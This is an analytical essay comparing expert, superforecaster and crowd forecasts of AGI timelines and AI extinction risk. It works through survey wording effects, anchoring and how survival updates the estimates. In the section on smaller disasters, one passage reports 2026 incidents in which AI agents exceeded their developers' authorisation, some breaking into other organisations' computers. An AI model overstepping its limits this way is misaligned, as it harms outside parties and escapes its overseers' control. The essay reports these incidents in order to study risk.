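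LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI in the Oxford survey only has to match a typical human in most professions. It should arrive well before LEAP's AGI if it covers cognitive work alone, but either could come first if HLMI includes physical work.

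In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in LEAP they expect AGI three years earlier than experts do. Their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 have also risen more. Among panelists who gave a rating in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.

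Even the newer forecasts may be too low. In the same LEAP round, experts expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's November figure of about a working week is for 50% success, which gives much longer horizons, but it still suggests that both year-end forecasts were much too low.

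Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has two long-running questions about general AI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which is easier to achieve than the XPT's advanced AI, and the other is about the "first general AI system", which is harder.

| Metaculus question | October 2022 | Mid-2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI system | 2028 | May 2027 | August 2028 |
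| First general AI system | 2040 | July 2032 | October 2032 |

The 2025 dates come from saved copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). The forecast date for the general system, the harder of the two, moved eight years earlier between 2022 and 2025, then hardly changed. The date for the weakly general system moved earlier, then later again, and is now about where it was in 2022. In June 2026 Metaculus gave only an even chance that the weakly general system would arrive between November 2026 and March 2032.

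Since the XPT's advanced AI falls between the two in difficulty, the July 2026 dates suggest that it will arrive between 2028 and 2032. In 2022 the superforecasters' 90% confidence range for it ran from 2035 to 2120. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, it will arrive before that range begins. But most people on Metaculus have not passed the tests that superforecasters have, and some XPT participants thought the site's forecasts were too optimistic about AI.

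### Superforecasters as a standard for the Oxford surveys

On the AI outcomes that can be checked, superforecasters expected less progress than happened, and less than experts did. Their 2022 dates are therefore a poor reason to mark the Oxford median of 2040 as too early, since using them as the standard would build the same caution into the verdict. Moving those dates earlier by some number of years would not fix this, because underestimating a test score in 2025 does not show how far someone has misjudged the arrival of HLMI.

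The 2026 dates are a better standard because the panelists have seen what current systems can do. These dates are also closer to Oxford's. An even chance of HLMI by 2040 is compatible with LEAP's later date for AGI if HLMI means cognitive work at a typical human level, but it looks early if machines must also do physical jobs. The new dates cannot show that the Oxford respondents reasoned well in 2012, though, because superforecasters are now using evidence that nobody had then.

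The question about Bostrom will provide a more direct test at the end of 2030. The five AI experts gave a 9% chance that he would affirm AGI by then, and superforecasters gave 1%. The result will clearly favour the AI experts if he does, but it will favour superforecasters only slightly if he does not, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

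## Can the catastrophe probabilities be scored?

In 2008 the median conference participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone before 2100. Humanity's survival in the 18 years since is very weak evidence about whether 5% was a good estimate, because survival to this point was likely under almost any forecast.

Humanity's survival to 2026 is only weak evidence for a low forecast over a high one. If the danger is the same every year and the chance of extinction over the 92 years to 2100 is p, the chance of surviving the first 18 years is (1 − p)^(18/92). This is 99.0% for the 5% forecast and 87.3% for a forecast of 50%, so survival favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.13. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 53% chance.

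Waiting until 2100 will not settle the matter either. If humanity survives, the factor favouring a forecast of 5% over one of 50% will have risen to only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50). For closer forecasts, such as 5% and the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%, survival would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.05.

A constant yearly rate is also unrealistic, because superintelligent AI cannot kill anyone before it exists. A constant rate puts about 20% of the danger in the first 18 years. If those years held only 2% of it, the two forecasters would have given humanity a 99.9% and a 98.6% chance of reaching 2026, and the factor would fall to 1.01.

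Experts place most of the risk after 2030. In a May and June 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%, so even then nine-tenths of the risk through 2100 comes after 2030.

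Only survivors can do this calculation, however high the risk was. The lower death tolls on the 2008 questionnaire avoid this problem because they would leave survivors. Participants gave a 10% chance that AI would kill at least a million people by 2100. At a constant rate, this implies a 2% chance by 2026, so it is no surprise that such an event hasn't happened.

### Comparing the estimates

The outcome cannot show which forecasts were more accurate, so they can only be compared with one another. The table lists each group's estimates. The 2022 and 2023 ESPAI results and the XPT medians come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 ESPAI result comes from Portfolio.

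| Survey | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | 2100 | None | 5% (median) |
| Oxford, 2012–2013 | Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None | HLMI exists at some point | 18% (mean) |
| ESPAI, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | HLMI, on the stricter definition, exists at some point | 5% each time (median) |
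| ESPAI, 2023 and 2024 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5%, then 10% (median) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| XPT experts on AI, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| XPT experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 4.75% (median) |
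| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (median) |

The XPT figures are the best match for the 2008 estimate, because the event and deadline are nearly the same, neither question is conditional, and both results are medians. The 2008 figure is almost identical to that of the general existential-risk experts, though there were only 15 of them. It is also compatible with the AI experts' answers. Their median was 3%, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75%, so the 2008 participants were clearly more worried than the superforecasters.

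The 2008 participants put the risk of extinction from all causes at 19%, compared with 6% for the XPT's experts and 1% for its superforecasters. Their 5% for AI was about a quarter of their total, while the XPT experts' 3% was half of theirs. The median LEAP expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people who study such risks now rank AI higher among them, even where their estimate for AI itself is no higher than in 2008.

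The closest match for the 2012–2013 figure of 18% is ESPAI's "extremely bad" question, which also had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes of HLMI. The 18% should be compared with that question's means, which were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 2023 mean is half the Oxford figure and close to the 7% from Oxford's two technical groups. The selection of respondents explains the drop better than ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate because more capable machines should be more dangerous.

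One person could consistently hold both Oxford estimates, 5% from the 2008 survey and 18% from the 2012–2013 survey. The 18% is a mean, is conditional on HLMI existing, has no deadline, and includes catastrophes that leave people alive. Each of these differences tends to make it higher than the 2008 figure.

### From a risk given HLMI to a risk by 2100

Converting the 18% into a risk by 2100 shows how much these differences matter. Imagine one respondent who gave all of the survey's overall answers, as Müller and Bostrom published them. The conversion has three steps:

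- HLMI exists by 2070, which leaves 30 years of the period. On a straight line from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, the chance is 84%. As on the questionnaire, this assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science.
- Superintelligence follows within 30 years. The respondent gave this a 75% chance, and we assume that the wait does not depend on when HLMI arrives.
- Superintelligence leads to an existential catastrophe. The chance is 18% if only superintelligence can cause one, if it is certain to follow HLMI eventually, and if the danger does not depend on the date. We also assume that the catastrophe comes soon after superintelligence.

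Multiplying these gives

0.84 × 0.75 × 0.18 ≈ 11%.

On those assumptions, the result is slightly too low, because it leaves out cases such as HLMI arriving in 2075 and superintelligence five years later. It is too high if a catastrophe could take decades to unfold or a world war could halt research.

The 11% still depends on a mean, but ESPAI's answers suggest how far below the mean the median could be. For an "extremely bad" outcome, ESPAI's mean was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while its median was 5% in both years. If the Oxford answers were similarly skewed, their median was about 6% to 10%, and the same steps give a risk by 2100 of 4% to 6%. If half of those catastrophes would be extinctions, the risk of extinction is 2% to 3%. The 2012–2013 respondents may therefore have been no more worried about extinction than the 2008 participants, even though their published figure is more than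 three times as high.

The conversion also widens the gap between the groups. For the TOP100 group, multiplying the chances of HLMI by 2070 (90%), superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (50%) and catastrophe (8%) gives 3.6%. For the AGI group, the corresponding chances are at least 90%, 90% and 24%, which gives at least 19%. The AGI group's estimate of catastrophe was three times the TOP100's, but its implied risk by 2100 is more than five times as high because it also expected superintelligence to follow sooner.

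However, the assumption that superintelligence will certainly follow HLMI is doubtful for the TOP100 group. Suppose its typical member thought superintelligence was equally likely to arrive within 30 years of HLMI or never. An 8% risk given HLMI would then mean a 16% risk given superintelligence, and the group's risk by 2100 would double to about 7%. We can't tell from the published answers which figure is closer to what the group believed.

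### Do better forecasters see less risk?

If people who forecast other things accurately agreed about the danger from AI, that would be a reason to trust their estimates. Once 38 of their questions had resolved, the XPT organisers looked for such a pattern by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

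So the tournament's short-run results give no grounds for dismissing either the worried or the unworried participants as poor forecasters. But a modest link between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk could exist without showing up in these results, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and many were on subjects such as climate technology, where success may depend on different knowledge.

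The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress that AI had made by 2025, but this doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate. The XPT superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. If all of their 0.38% extinction risk depends on AGI, becoming certain that AGI was coming would raise that risk to only about 0.5%. The AI experts' figures, 87% for AGI and 3% for extinction, imply a risk given AGI of about 3.4%, almost seven times as high. This comparison is rough, because different numbers of people answered the two questions. Still, it shows that the groups disagree mainly about what AGI would do to humanity, and AI's scores on mathematics tests can't resolve that.

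Earlier AGI may still raise the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, because it leaves more years in which something can go wrong and gives people less time to prepare. LEAP's experts considered such a catastrophe five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. By 2030, AI in the rapid scenario can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, while in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. If they are right, people who underestimated AI progress probably underestimated the danger as well, but by an unknown amount.

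### Smaller disasters

Some questions about smaller AI disasters will resolve much sooner. LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031.

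*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains far gloomier forecasts. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study. The experts judged that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If each of those 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

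The 85% and 16% forecasts may conflict less than they appear to. The Delphi experts' list included slow harms such as inequality and unemployment, which LEAP's question about a single event would probably exclude. The listed risks also overlap, so one cyberattack could count as several. Even so, if no catastrophe on that scale happens by the end of 2030, that will be evidence that experts who assess AI risks one at a time overestimate them, and a reason to suspect that their extinction estimates are also too high.

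A smaller disaster before 2030 would be harder to interpret. It would show that AI can cause great harm, but it could also make extinction less likely. Some LEAP panelists expected such warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents went beyond what the developers had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. This supports one premise of the argument for extinction risk, that capable systems may do things their developers did not intend and failed to prevent. The harm was far short of mass death, and the incidents do not show that such a system could overpower humanity or that people could not stop it.

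### Why does 5% keep coming up?

The 2008 participants' median was 5%, as was the ESPAI median for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One explanation is that thoughtful people settle on this figure because it reflects something real about the danger.

AI Impacts makes the best case that the ESPAI figure reflects what researchers believe. Respondents in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, the second in one of three versions, and the median was 5% or 10% for every wording. People who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on people who were already worried about AI. Even if the 5% of respondents who left early and a further 5% who skipped the question were the least worried of all, including them would still leave the medians at 5%.

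The median can stay the same even when opinion shifts considerably. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023 only 38% did, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. This can happen because people favour round numbers, so their answers cluster, and the median barely changes until the middle respondent falls in a different cluster. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, so the middle respondent was among the 20% who answered at least 5% but below 10%, most of whom probably wrote exactly 5%.

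When the median does move, it can exaggerate the change. The median answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but researchers became only slightly more worried. The share of respondents who gave at least 10%, with the three versions of the question combined, rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean for the version in the table rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

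A similar survey also produced a lower median than ESPAI's 5%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about the same five outcomes in a survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences as ESPAI's early respondents, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Researchers may have been less worried that year. If they weren't, similar people answering a similar question can give medians that differ by a factor of two and a half.

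#### Effects of the wording

In 2023, one version of the direct question was about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%. Another version was about humans failing to control advanced AI and this causing the same result. Its median was 10%, although it describes a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The second version spells out how the disaster would happen, so the higher median may reflect the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008. The medians exaggerate the difference, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in the second version and 47% did in the first.

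The third version set a deadline of 100 years. Some respondents probably took the deadline into account, since only 41% gave a probability of at least 10%, but the median was 5%, the same as with no deadline.

The two kinds of question produced a bigger discrepancy. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, while the mean was 16.2% when they gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment. The five-outcome question should have produced the higher figure, because "extremely bad" ought to include extinction and disempowerment, and the question assumed HLMI existed. The format may explain the difference, since someone with no idea might give 20% to each of five outcomes but 50% to a yes-or-no question. The Oxford form in 2012–2013 had five outcomes, so its 18% might have been higher if Müller and Bostrom had asked only for the chance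 of catastrophe.

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a follow-up to the XPT with members of the public. The organisers gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results asked whether experts' high estimates for AI might also result from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers already in mind. People who answer in percentages may think only of numbers from 1 to 99.

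One reply is that the lightning example is also an anchor, because it draws people towards tiny numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the public's answers are easy to move, but not which answers are better. AI Impacts adds that the effect has been found only once, and that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that they all meant a tiny risk. If they were only making mistakes with small numbers, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have made fewer of them, but that group gave similar or slightly higher estimates.

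These replies are fairly convincing about researchers who meant to express a serious risk, but less so about the number itself. People may choose 5% over 3% or 7% because they prefer round numbers, and anchoring could turn a vague sense that disaster is unlikely but possible into 5% as easily as 1%.

#### Selection and imitation

Selection can have a very large effect on such estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from ESPAI's. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for ESPAI's researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, but selection is probably not the only cause of the difference, because they also answered more than two years later than the researchers and picked from ranges.

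The 2008 participants were also much more self-selected than ESPAI's respondents, but their estimate for AI was no higher than the ESPAI median 15 years later. Perhaps the 2100 deadline in their question offset the effect of selection.

People may also repeat figures they have read. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's direct question, and the resulting estimate of 10% equals the human median for 2024. The researchers do not treat the answers as independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls. AI researchers read those polls too. If they take 5% as the normal answer, they will keep giving it in later surveys, whatever the danger is. Such copying cannot easily explain the first ESPAI result,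 from 2016, when there were few earlier polls to copy. AI Impacts also notes that its invitations link to past results that do not give extinction much prominence.

Researchers' priorities are another test of whether they mean what they say. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, according to Portfolio. That seems low for people who see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, though they could take that risk seriously and still worry more about harms that are already happening. Among ESPAI's respondents in 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

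Respondents may also have had something other than extinction in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which outcomes they were imagining, and that some mentioned other dangers in their comments. A researcher who gave 5% to "extremely bad" might have been thinking mostly of permanent dictatorship, and that answer would not be comparable with the 2008 figure, which is also 5%.

The repeated 5% figure is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers do not regard the risk as negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 10%.
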